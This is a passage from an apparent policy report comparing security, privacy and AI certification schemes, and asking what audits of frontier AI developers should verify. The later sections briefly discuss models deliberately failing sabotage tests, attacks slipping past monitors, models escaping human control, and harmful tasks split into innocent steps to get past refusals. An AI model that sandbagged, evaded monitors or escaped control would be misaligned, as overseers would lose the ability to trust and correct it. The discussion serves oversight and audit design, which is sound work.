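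The researchers tested the scans by building a fake online shop with 35 deliberate flaws. A remote scan could detect 29 of them, and the rules required the owner to fix 26 of those. The researchers bought or tried six scanning services, four of them approved by the council, and after each scan repaired only what the service demanded. All six eventually certified the shop.

| Scanning service | Price | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left at certification |
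|---|---|---|---|
| A (approved) | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| B (approved) | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| C (approved) | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| D (approved, same scanning system as C) | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| E (not approved) | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| F (not approved) | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

The rules required the owner to fix all seven flaws that remained under the best service. None of the services noticed that an attacker could type database commands into the customer login form, a flaw with a severity of 9.8. Some detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which the rules treat as an automatic failure, but certified the shop anyway.

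Rahaman and colleagues then ran a gentler scan on 1,203 real online shops and found a disqualifying violation at 86 per cent of them. They did not test on-site audits, and the council has since replaced the edition of the standard they used, so the figures may no longer hold. Their experiment shows that the rules were poorly enforced, but it also shows an advantage of prescriptive rules. They could prove the scanning services wrong because the standard defines what counts as failing. A researcher who disputed an ISO/IEC 27001 certifier's decision would have to challenge the company's own judgement of what risk is acceptable.

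The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme also prescribes safeguards in five basic areas, including firewalls, malware protection and prompt software updates. Companies assess themselves and a certifier reviews the answers, or they pay for a higher level at which an assessor tests their systems. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), produced for the government's technology department, DSIT, surveyed 53 organisations that held ISO/IEC 27001 certificates but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42 per cent reported meeting only some of the scheme's basic controls. The sample is small and the organisations judged themselves, but the result is consistent with the fact that ISO/IEC 27001 lets each company choose its own safeguards.

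### Data protection: assessments and seals

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, has its own instruments, which concern harm to the people whose data a company uses. This may be quite different from harm to the company. For example, even perfect security would not make it lawful for an employer to rank its staff for redundancy by reading their private messages.

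Under Article 35, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The employer above would have to describe the planned ranking system, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to staff, and set out how it will reduce them. If a high risk would remain, Article 36 requires the employer to consult the data protection authority before going ahead. This is a threshold of sorts, but the employer rates the risk itself. An employer that rates the remaining risk as medium need not consult the authority, publish the assessment, or involve any independent party.

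Articles 42 and 43 provide for voluntary outside certification. GDPR.eu's *Art. 42 GDPR Certification* shows that it covers a company's "processing operations" rather than the company as a whole. The payroll supplier could have its salary calculations certified and leave out its marketing database. *Article 42 Certification* requires the supplier to give the certifier all the information and access needed for the procedure. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the certifier or the authority must withdraw it if the company stops meeting the requirements. Even a valid certificate does not relieve the company of its legal duties.

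Eurosmart's *Data protection* describes a route for certification schemes that are meant to apply across the EU. Once the criteria are written, the scheme's owner submits them to a national data protection authority. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, then examines them. If it approves them for the whole EU, the scheme becomes a European Data Protection Seal. A certifier still needs accreditation before it can issue certificates.

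Approving these seals has taken a long time. The first, announced in the European Centre for Certification and Privacy's *Europrivacy* (2022), came more than four years after the regulation took effect. The Dutch certifier Brand Compliance got approval for its seal in December 2024. By August 2026 the official register, the EDPB's *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, had 17 entries. Europrivacy has two of them, one for general use and one for companies outside Europe that receive European data. Others are national schemes from countries such as Germany and Austria, and some cover only a narrow area, such as cloud services.

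The register lists schemes but not how many certificates have been issued under them, so it is hard to establish how many companies hold one. Eight years on, the GDPR has a well-defined legal procedure for certification and a short list of approved schemes. But there is little public evidence that companies use these schemes widely, even though people sometimes cite the GDPR as a model of mature certification.

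A company can also certify its handling of personal data to ISO/IEC 27701. The first edition, from 2019, was an extension of ISO/IEC 27001 and a company could not be certified to it alone, but the 2025 edition allows this. It requires a privacy management system with a cycle of policy, risk assessment, chosen controls and internal review. It has separate controls for organisations that decide how to use personal data and for those that process it on someone else's behalf.

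An ISO/IEC 27701 certificate is not a GDPR certificate, although their subjects overlap. Article 43 of the GDPR requires certifiers to work under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, while management system certifiers work under ISO/IEC 17021-1. European law therefore distinguishes a sound process for managing privacy from a particular use of data that meets the rules.

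### Who decides how much risk is too much

| Instrument | What someone checks | Who sets the acceptable level of risk |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 27701 | The company's system for managing risk, within a scope it chose | The company |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Whether the company's controls met broad criteria over a period | The company, though readers can judge the exceptions |
| Penetration test | Whether skilled attackers get in, within an agreed scope and time | Whoever reads the findings |
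| PCI DSS | Whether the company applies prescribed safeguards | The card industry |
| GDPR impact assessment | Usually nothing, unless the company reports a high remaining risk | The company, then the authority it consults |
| GDPR certification | Whether a particular use of data meets approved criteria | The scheme's owner, with regulators' approval |

Most of these documents show that a company manages its risks by a recognised process, but few state that the remaining risk is below a fixed level. Even PCI DSS sets limits only for individual flaws and safeguards, so a shop that meets all of them still does not know how likely it is to lose card numbers next year. The newer ISO/IEC 42001, for organisations that develop or use AI, is also a management system standard.

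There are good reasons to certify processes. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of research on which security measures work, quotes an argument about American banking rules that organisational requirements age more slowly than technical ones and are easier for regulators to check. A payroll supplier and a nuclear power station also need different safeguards, so a single list would suit neither. But a process certificate carries less information. A customer who learns that two suppliers both hold ISO/IEC 27001 still can't tell which is harder to breach.

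South Korea has decided that its own certificate, modelled on ISO/IEC 27001, gave too little assurance. After a breach at the retailer Coupang, which held the certificate, Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines* reported that the authorities had certified 263 companies by December 2025 and had never revoked a certificate. In April 2026 the government announced a reform, which the law firm Shin & Kim describes as a move away from reviews of documents. Assessors will visit sites, watch live demonstrations and carry out penetration tests, and regulators will have clear grounds to revoke a certificate if a company leaves serious faults unrepaired. Telecommunications companies and data centres will face stricter requirements than small firms. The full system is due in 2027, so there are no results yet.

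### Do certified companies suffer fewer breaches?

Comparing breach rates at certified and uncertified companies can make certificates look more or less effective than they are. Careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate, which would make it look effective even if it did nothing. Companies with valuable data attract more attacks and also face more demands for certificates, which would make a useful certificate look worthless. Woods and Böhme's *SoK* shows how such simple statistical comparisons produce spurious results.

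Breach counts are unreliable as well. Industry estimates in *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) suggest that the true number of breaches is 3 to 30 times the reported number. The undercount may also differ between certified and uncertified companies. Suppose 1,000 certified companies suffer 40 breaches and detect and report a quarter of them, while 1,000 uncertified companies suffer 100 and detect and report a tenth. Both groups would report 10 breaches, and a researcher who relied on the reports would conclude that certification has no effect.

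Direct evidence on ISO/IEC 27001 is very thin. A student thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations, but its sample is 40 large breaches, which can't show how often certified companies avoid breaches. Some researchers have looked at share prices instead. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* finds a positive reaction to 111 announcements of certification. That reaction measures investors' expectations of the certificate, which may be wrong.

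DSIT's evaluation of Cyber Essentials cites insurance data from 2022 in which certified organisations made 80 per cent fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. A British minister later put the figure at 92 per cent, The Record reported. Comparing organisations with the same policy removes one source of error, but certified organisations probably differ from the rest in other ways. Only about 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations, fewer than 1 per cent, held the certificate in early 2024. In DSIT's surveys, organisations that had held the certificate rated their worry about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for those that never had. The certificate may have made them worry, or worried organisations may have sought it. But 35 per cent of users first got certified mainly because a government contract required it, so not all of them chose the scheme out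 of caution. The claims data are encouraging, but they don't show how much of the gap the certificate caused.

The evaluation also repeats a claim that the scheme's controls stop 99 per cent of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. The research behind this claim is weaker than the figure suggests. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* recounts that researchers invented four companies and drew 200 random vulnerabilities from a list of ten thousand real ones. Of these, 137 would have affected the companies, and the controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5 per cent of the 137. The researchers assumed that the companies installed updates on time, which real companies often fail to do. They also chose vulnerabilities at random, whereas real attackers use only about 5 per cent of known vulnerabilities and pick the ones that give the best return for their effort.

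*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* reviews 18 studies of particular safeguards at real organisations. Its results help explain why a certificate might predict little. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, cut the risk of compromise for individual Microsoft accounts by 99 per cent. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared organisations, it found that multi-factor authentication was the least associated with fewer claims of the 11 controls it tested. This may be because companies use it inconsistently, or because large companies face more capable attackers. The review finds that how a company runs a control matters more than whether it has one, and concludes that laws requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk much.

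That conclusion would count against prescriptive standards as well as certificates for good process, but it may be too strong. Few of the 18 studies could separate cause from correlation. One of them, a survey of Israeli companies, linked six simple measures, including strong passwords and up-to-date software, with a fall from 80 to 42 per cent in the share reporting an attack. The measures resemble those on a basic checklist, though this survey also relied on companies' own reports.

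Research on American hospitals also distinguishes having security measures from practising them. In *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, Kwon and Johnson (2013) studied 243 hospitals and found that, in those with mature security operations, complying with regulations had no effect on actual security. Breaches, however, lowered compliance. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) later followed hospitals over time. Hospitals that used more security systems did not have fewer breaches, according to Security Magazine's summary of the study, *Greater Hospital IT Security Doesn't Mean Fewer Cyberattacks* (2018). Angst and colleagues did find fewer breaches at hospitals that had built security into their daily routines, although the benefit took time to appear. A yearly surveillance visit could in principle detect such a change, but a Type 1 report could not.

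Some of the best evidence that an outside check can prevent breaches comes from financial auditing. Auditors of listed companies test the computer controls behind the accounts, and PCAOB inspectors sometimes find that an audit firm has tested them badly. The firm then has a reason to improve that has little to do with how careful any one client is, so researchers can separate the effect of the audit from that of the client's own care. In *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, Liu (2025) used these inspections and cases where auditors learned from a breach at another client. Liu found that clients of auditors who improved their testing of computer controls were significantly less likely to suffer a breach.

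## Do existing AI standards already fill the gap?

The best candidate for a shared audit method is ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for AI management systems. It is meant for organisations of any size that provide or use AI (ISO, 2023). Certifiers already audit companies against it, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds rules on how certifiers must work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all hold certificates. If ISO/IEC 42001 is the shared method, AI has had a working audit system since 2024 and companies only need to use it more.

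### What the auditor examines

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001 and follows the same three-year cycle. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls in its Annex A, under nine objectives. A company can again leave out controls if it gives its reasons, and it may ignore the standard's advice on how to put the controls into practice, according to Splunk's *What Is ISO 42001 for AI?*

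Clauses 4 and 5, on the system's scope and the duties of senior managers, closely match their counterparts in ISO/IEC 27001. Clause 6 contains most of the substantive requirements. The company again sets its own criteria for judging risks, as Bastion's *ISO 42001 Requirements* explains, and decides how to treat each one. But it must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. Konfirmity, which like Bastion sells compliance services, notes that ISO/IEC 27001 has no equivalent assessment. Under clauses 8 to 10, the company carries out its plans, repeats the assessments when something significant changes, audits itself and corrects the causes of any failure.

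An auditor can learn a good deal from these clauses about how carefully a company behaves, but the standard sets no limit on any risk. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* tells customers that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", and a note in the standard's definitions says that controls may not always have the intended effect.

The companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to certifiers. ISO (2025) presents it as an AI supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets the general rules for them. It covers conflicts of interest, the technical knowledge audit staff need and how long an audit should take, with worked examples of the calculation. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) justifies the special competence rules by calling this a "new certification market".

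The market is new, and the first certificates were issued before these rules existed. The American accreditation body ANAB granted its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba. ISO/IEC 42006 appeared ten months later. *LAAF* (2026) describes the evidence on adoption as thin because the market is so new.

### What the developers' certificates cover

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate, issued by Schellman, in January 2025 and describes the scope only as "our AI management system". OpenAI's *Security & privacy* is more explicit, giving the scope as the company's consumer and business AI products and models, in its role as both producer and provider of AI. Google's certificate covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app.

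Other large suppliers have certified particular products. Microsoft has its 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat audited. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, started with four services in November 2024. A year later, its auditor completed the first surveillance audit with no findings.

Commercial demand helps explain these scopes. Schellman observes that companies usually draw the scope around the services they sell, because their customers ask for the certificate. That works well for payroll software, but a frontier model can be dangerous before it has any customers, for instance if someone steals a copy or if staff give it too much freedom on the company's own computers. A certificate for a chat app may not cover an unreleased model.

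### A clean audit and a dangerous model

Suppose a certifier visits a developer in March. That month, the developer's biologists give a harmless laboratory task to 100 untrained volunteers. Of the 50 who use the new model, 30 succeed, compared with 10 of the 50 who work without it. The biologists conclude that the model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen.

The auditor first checks the scope under clause 4.3. If it covers only released products, the new model may fall outside the audit. If it covers all models, the auditor asks for these records:

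| Clause | What the auditor asks for | What the developer produces |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | Proof that someone had authority to decide | The name of the executive responsible for releases |
| 6.1.2 and 8.2 | A risk assessment, updated after the new result | A report that rates biological misuse as a high risk |
| 6.1.3 and 8.3 | A plan for treating the risk | A filter that blocks questions about pathogens, and the executive's signed acceptance of the remaining risk |
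| 6.1.4 and 8.4 | An impact assessment | A description of who would suffer in an outbreak |

The records are complete and staff followed the procedure, so the auditor has no failure to report and the certificate remains valid. The audit did not require the auditor to repeat the trial, try to get past the filter, or judge whether a success rate of 60 per cent among novices is too high.

The developer could still fail under its own rules. Suppose they forbid the release of any model that more than doubles novices' success rate. This model triples the rate, from 20 to 60 per cent, so releasing it would break the rules. But the developer could first raise the limit from double to fourfold. A good auditor would question the timing, but the standard sets no maximum that the new limit would exceed.

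If the biologists get their result a week after the auditor's yearly visit, the auditor may not see it for a year. ISO/IEC 42006 has clauses on special audits between visits and on suspending or withdrawing a certificate. But under the general rules for certifiers, the usual ground for suspension is a serious or persistent failure of the management system. A dangerous ability in a model doesn't prove such a failure, since a developer that looked for the ability, found it and acted arguably has a working management system.

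Specialists largely agree on these limits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that a certificate shows that a company has a documented and audited process, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. The paper adds that the certifiers' own standard acknowledges this. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) makes the same point about AI that controls physical machines, such as robotaxis.

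Companies' announcements can make certification seem to cover more than it does. Anthropic lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements of its certified framework. An auditor can confirm that such testing takes place without judging whether the results are good enough.

### Guidance on how to measure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A developer applying it to the pathogen risk would decide who is responsible, work out who might misuse the model and how, choose tests, and act on the results. A 2024 supplement, AI 600-1, lists twelve risks of generative AI, including help with biological weapons. Both documents are voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone against them.

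NIST has also matched the framework, item by item, to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. For example, the framework's guideline on regularly reviewing risk management corresponds to the ISO clauses on repeating risk and impact assessments. A company that follows one document has therefore done much of the work for the other. This is good evidence that a shared approach to managing AI risk exists, but the approach doesn't specify which results are acceptable.

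NIST's newer guidance is closer to a tester's daily work. One draft, AI 800-1, deals with the misuse of powerful models. Another, AI 800-2, issued in January 2026, covers automated benchmark tests of language models, from choosing a test to reporting the score. ISO also has a technical specification from 2022, ISO/IEC TS 4213, that explains how to measure the performance of machine-learning classifiers, and a newer series, ISO/IEC 42119, that covers testing AI systems more generally. If testers follow such documents, their results become easier to compare, but someone else still has to decide what score a model needs.

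More detailed criteria exist for individual systems. The German research organisation Fraunhofer has written an AI Assessment Catalogue with six headings, including fairness, reliability, and safety and security. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the catalogue's detailed technical criteria with the organisational focus of ISO/IEC 42001, and recommends the catalogue to companies that assess their own products.

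### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act, like other European product laws, relies on technical standards to fill in the detail. In 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, took on the work. Following such a standard is voluntary. If the Commission finds that a standard reflects the law accurately, it lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Regulators then presume that a company following the standard complies with the part of the law it covers.

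The standards were due in April 2025. A timeline from the Council of the EU shows that the Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, with delivery projected for the second half of that year. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted a measure that allowed them to publish a draft without a final vote if it did well in public consultation, and to leave the comments for the next edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary.

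The first major result is EN 18286, a standard for quality management systems. In June 2026, CEN's *EN 18286* (2026) marked it "Not Harmonized" under the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records its adoption in July 2026 and lists it as in force from 14 October. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard covers the organisation behind an AI system, but it was written to match a specific legal duty.

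CEN has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, and Slovenia published its edition in May 2026 (CEN, *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001*, 2026). Buyers could easily confuse certification under this standard with compliance with the AI Act. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* warns that a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not automatically comply with the Act.

JTC 21's assignment covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. The Commission has endorsed a code of practice for those developers instead. A frontier developer could follow EN 18286 fully and still find no guidance in it on how much biological knowledge its model may have.

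### Testing an agent every three months

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing what an AI product does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American firm, created it for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as answering customers or processing invoices. The standard draws on ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework, according to Fieldguide (2026), a software company that holds the certificate. Testers put an agent through thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents and retest it at least every quarter.

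The accounting firm KPMG had one of its agents certified in this way. CFO Dive reports that testers ran more than 900 technical tests, including checks on whether the agent invented facts and whether it obeyed malicious instructions planted in its input. KPMG reported no critical or major vulnerabilities. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't provide this kind of finding about an agent's behaviour. How reassuring KPMG's result is depends on how the testers distinguish major faults from minor ones.

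AIUC also has more roles than a certifier would have under the ISO system. It maintains the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman or another audit firm collects further evidence. AIUC also sells insurance for agents. An insurer that has to pay for failures has a good reason to test strictly, but a company that earns money from certificates also has a reason to issue many of them. No separate accreditation body checks for customers how these incentives affect AIUC's certification.

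In October 2026 the AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2, announced a joint offering with AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination of a company's controls with an AIUC-1 certificate and quarterly retesting. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It is still a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027. The SOC 2 criteria may also change, because the AICPA is consulting on new ones until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

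The offering suits a bank that wants to buy a customer-service agent, but it is less useful for judging a frontier model. The testers examine the finished agent, with its filters and restricted tasks, and many agents run on a model that another company trained. The same model might behave quite differently in another product or without its safeguards.

| Standard | Voluntary? | What it covers | Does it fix a pass mark? | Who may certify |
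|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | An organisation, within its chosen scope | No, the company sets its own risk criteria | Accredited certifiers |
| NIST framework and evaluation guidance | Yes | An organisation's risk management, and methods for testing models | No | Nobody |
| ISO standards on AI testing | Yes | Methods for testing systems and models | No | They produce measurements, not certificates |
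| EN 18286 | Yes, with a legal advantage once listed | The organisation behind a high-risk system | No | Usually the provider checks itself; approved bodies check some systems |
| AIUC-1 | Yes | An AI agent | Partly, since testers grade faults by severity | AIUC, with auditors it accredits |
| AICPA and AIUC offering (pilot) | Yes | An agent and its supplier's controls | Partly, as for AIUC-1 | Accounting firms and AIUC |

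### Did every field begin with process?

Standards bodies and assurance firms reasonably reply that mature fields began with standards like these. Desai points out that her profession spent decades developing its rules for finance, cybersecurity and privacy. EVS, Estonia's standards body, places ISO/IEC 42001 in a line of standards that began with quality management and continued with environmental management and information security. An auditor has little to examine when a company has no list of its AI systems and no record of its tests, so it makes sense to require these first. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) accepts part of this argument. It describes the process standards as a usable baseline for certification that should be built on, and finds that none of them gives assurance about outcomes.

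Many of the people who make this argument also earn money from it. BSI sells both standards and certification, and ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the 31 pages of ISO/IEC 42006. Schellman certified Anthropic and also works on AIUC-1 audits. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes a report in which the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart present AI as a source of new business for accountants. The argument may still be right, but the history of auditing only partly supports it.

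Financial auditing developed in the opposite order. Auditors gave opinions on the accounts for more than a century before American law required a separate opinion on the controls behind them. Information security did begin with process, but ISO/IEC 27001, first published in 2005, still lets each company decide how much risk to accept. A process standard can evidently go decades without covering the product unless someone writes separate criteria for it.

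If someone wrote such criteria for frontier models, certifiers could build on ISO/IEC 42006. ISO notes that schemes for certifying AI products can incorporate this standard, so its rules on competence and conflicts of interest could also apply to certifying a model.

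## What should an audit of a frontier developer verify?

Anyone writing audit criteria for a frontier developer must first decide what the criteria apply to. In financial auditing, this is already settled. A listed company publishes a balance sheet, an income statement and a few other statements for a fixed period, and accounting standards determine what each must contain. The standards also determine which subsidiaries count as part of the company, so managers can't leave out one that is losing money. Enron's partnerships were damaging because the company used them to get around those limits.

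Frontier developers publish no such set of statements. A developer may release a safety framework, a blog post and a system card (a document that describes how it tested a new model), and it largely decides what goes into each. Someone who agrees to audit "the company's safety" must therefore first choose what to examine, and Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that auditors have no standard to guide that choice.

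In an early proposal, *Auditing large language models* (2023), Mökander and colleagues divided audits into three layers. Governance audits would examine the developer's procedures and division of responsibility, model audits would examine what a model can do before anyone adapts it to a particular use, and application audits would examine the products built on it. Governance and application audits already had precedents in other kinds of software, so the independent model audit was the main addition. Mökander and colleagues also argued that checking compliance alone would give too little assurance, partly because there were hardly any standards to comply with.

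Auditors can now also check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). An audit could now examine five main things: the model's dangerous abilities and tendencies, its safeguards, the company's compliance with its framework, the company's argument that risk is low, and the organisation as a whole.

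### From the model to the company's argument

Most outside assessors have tested what models can do, such as carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a pathogen, and, increasingly, what they tend to do, such as deceive people. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of the nonprofit's evaluation reports, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Such tests resemble ordinary product testing and can reveal a danger before it harms anyone. But they can't show how much risk the company is running, because strong controls may make a very capable model fairly safe to use, and a weaker model may do serious harm if a customer connects it to the wrong tools.

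Other testers try to get past the safeguards: the model's refusals, the filters that block dangerous questions and the monitoring that should catch misuse. Their findings apply to one product in one configuration, and the company may relax a filter a week later.

A compliance auditor checks a company against its own promises. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The auditor can use the safety framework as it stands, turn it into a list of controls and check each one, or turn it into a list of processes and grade how mature each is. If the framework promises a biological test before every release, for example, one control might be that a named executive sees the results before approving the launch. The work resembles a SOC 2 audit, and the auditor doesn't have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Many people outside the field seem to have this kind of audit in mind. The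 Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) compares AI auditors, who verify safety protocols and legal compliance, to accounting firms. Illinois has written a compliance audit into law.

However, a company can keep every promise in a weak framework. Homewood and colleagues treat whether the framework is good enough as a question for a separate "adequacy" review. They also mention that some companies define acceptable risk relative to what competitors have released. If several companies did so, each could pass its compliance audit while the whole industry became more dangerous.

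An auditor can instead examine the company's argument that risk is low, which developers sometimes present as a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. Suppose a developer argues that its model won't sabotage the company's software because the model failed at sabotage in tests and a monitoring system would catch any attempt. The auditor would ask whether the model might have failed on purpose, and whether anyone has tried to get an attack past the monitors. This review can expose a weak framework as well as a weak safeguard. But the auditor depends on the facts in the document, and may learn nothing about risks the company's argument doesn't cover.

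### A stronger model behind the tested one

Suppose a developer sells model A, and outside testers find that it fails the hardest hacking tasks and that its filters withstand two weeks of attacks. Meanwhile, the company's engineers use model B, an unreleased, more capable model that has no filters and can change code on the company's servers. The testers' report on A is accurate, but a customer who reads it learns nothing about B.

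| Subject of the audit | What the auditor could truthfully report | Would the auditor find out about B? |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities and tendencies | A fails the hardest hacking tasks | No |
| Safeguards | A's filters withstood two weeks of attacks | No |
| Compliance with the framework | The company ran every test it had promised | Only if the framework covers internal use |
| The company's argument | The case for releasing A is sound | Only if the argument covers B or the reviewer asks about other models |
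| The whole organisation | B exists, and these employees can use it | Probably, if the auditor sees enough internal records |

Developers use models internally before releasing them. Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

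Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why a model used inside a company may be riskier than its public counterpart. Companies often give researchers "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to launch training runs or direct other AI systems, which no outside customer could use it to do. Users and journalists draw attention to a public model's misbehavior, but outsiders see no such signs of trouble with an internal one. Engineers may also keep retraining the internal model, so an auditor who visits once a year may examine a version that nobody uses a month later.

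*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that rules for developers' internal use of AI appeared to be absent. Laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice now address internal use, and outsiders have begun to examine it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR describes the exercise as "entity-based rather than model-specific" and designed it to recur periodically, whether or not a company is about to release something.

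### The organisation as the unit of audit

Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed case for auditing the whole company. They describe four ways to make an abstraction error, the kind of error in the example above.

The simplest form is portfolio blindness, in which auditors treat the most visible or best-behaved system as representative of all the others. In configuration drift, the model stays the same but its surroundings change, as when the company gives a tested chatbot access to a new tool. In the third form, an auditor examines each part correctly but misjudges how the parts work together. A model might refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out when another program breaks the task into small, innocent-looking steps. The fourth is a mismatch in security, where a company protects its public product well but leaves its training systems or stored weights exposed. Brundage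 and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

Even careful auditors can make these mistakes, because the easiest part of a company to examine may not be the riskiest. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the lead auditor to examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance together. Governance includes how the company makes decisions and whether staff feel pressure to cut corners.

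The hardware matters because it is hard to train or run a large model without leaving a trace in the computing records. If the company's disclosed models account for only 70 per cent of its computing use, the auditor can ask what used the other 30 per cent. It might be harmless research or model B. Interviews and decision records help the auditor judge how far to trust the company's documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks access to people matters more than access to data. He thinks an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none.

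Within the company, auditors would examine four categories of risk. The first is intentional misuse, such as fraud, cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons. The second is unintended behaviour, from deleting a customer's files to escaping human control. The third is information security, which includes the theft of models and user data. The fourth, "emergent social phenomena", covers harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm.

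To test the list, Brundage and colleagues compared it with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. The list covered every entry except those that didn't involve frontier AI, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and those that did little damage, such as invented citations in a textbook. This is reassuring about harms people have already noticed, but less so about events inside companies, which may never reach a public database, or catastrophes that haven't happened yet.

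The list omits structural risks, such as a gradual loss of skills as people leave more of their thinking to AI, because an auditor would struggle to trace them to one company's actions. Existing rules cover less than the list does. The policies of major developers fully cover only information security, and the laws in California and New York don't cover the social category at all.

The whole organisation is the only one of the five candidates that gives an auditor a good chance of finding model B, but it is also the hardest to reach a verdict on. An auditor might find excellent tests, poor server security and a release committee that usually listens to its safety staff. There is no accepted way to combine such findings into a single conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for research on an "organizational safety and security case" to fill it. For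 now, they accept audits that concentrate on one part of the company, provided the auditor explains how the conclusion relates to the rest.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members develop frontier models, prefers a smaller role for outsiders. It sees value in having them confirm a developer's evaluations and safety claims "in appropriate contexts", but does not cover broader audits or checks of legal compliance. Its members would have to pay for a broader audit and deal with its findings, but the narrower task is also the one assessors know best how to do.

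### Should one body gather the facts and judge them?

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticises Brundage and colleagues for bundling different jobs together. In a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, he distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. Counting how many volunteers succeed with the model's help in the laboratory trial described earlier generates a fact. Analysis means deciding whether that result, together with the filters and the release plan, shows that the risk is low.

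Shlegeris thinks that running individual tests and writing the overall assessment probably require different skills, and he doubts that one organisation should do both. He also expects that when AI is at its most dangerous, outsiders will generate only a small share of the relevant facts and companies will report the rest. The analyst will work several steps away from any single test. On this view, people who try to break into a developer's servers would gain little from working for the same organisation as those who write the assessment.

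Shlegeris classifies 13 entries, some real projects and some proposals. Six generate facts, including tests of dangerous abilities and attempts to break through security. Five analyse evidence, including reviews of companies' safety arguments. Only METR's *Frontier Risk Report* and the proposal by Brundage and colleagues do both. Shlegeris's own organisation, Redwood, has reviewed evidence from OpenAI, so he knows the work but also favours a division of labour that suits Redwood.

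The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire subcontractors with different skills, so the people who attack the servers and the people who judge the result can work for different companies. The two sides still disagree about whether the people judging the result should be able to order new tests. The Wirecard case suggests they should, because an analyst who could only study the company's evidence would have to rely on documents like the ones that misled EY.

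Keeping the jobs apart has an advantage, because people are often slow to find fault with their own tests. A possible compromise is to do both kinds of work but mostly as separate projects, as METR does. METR also lists its evaluations separately from its reviews of developers' risk assessments.

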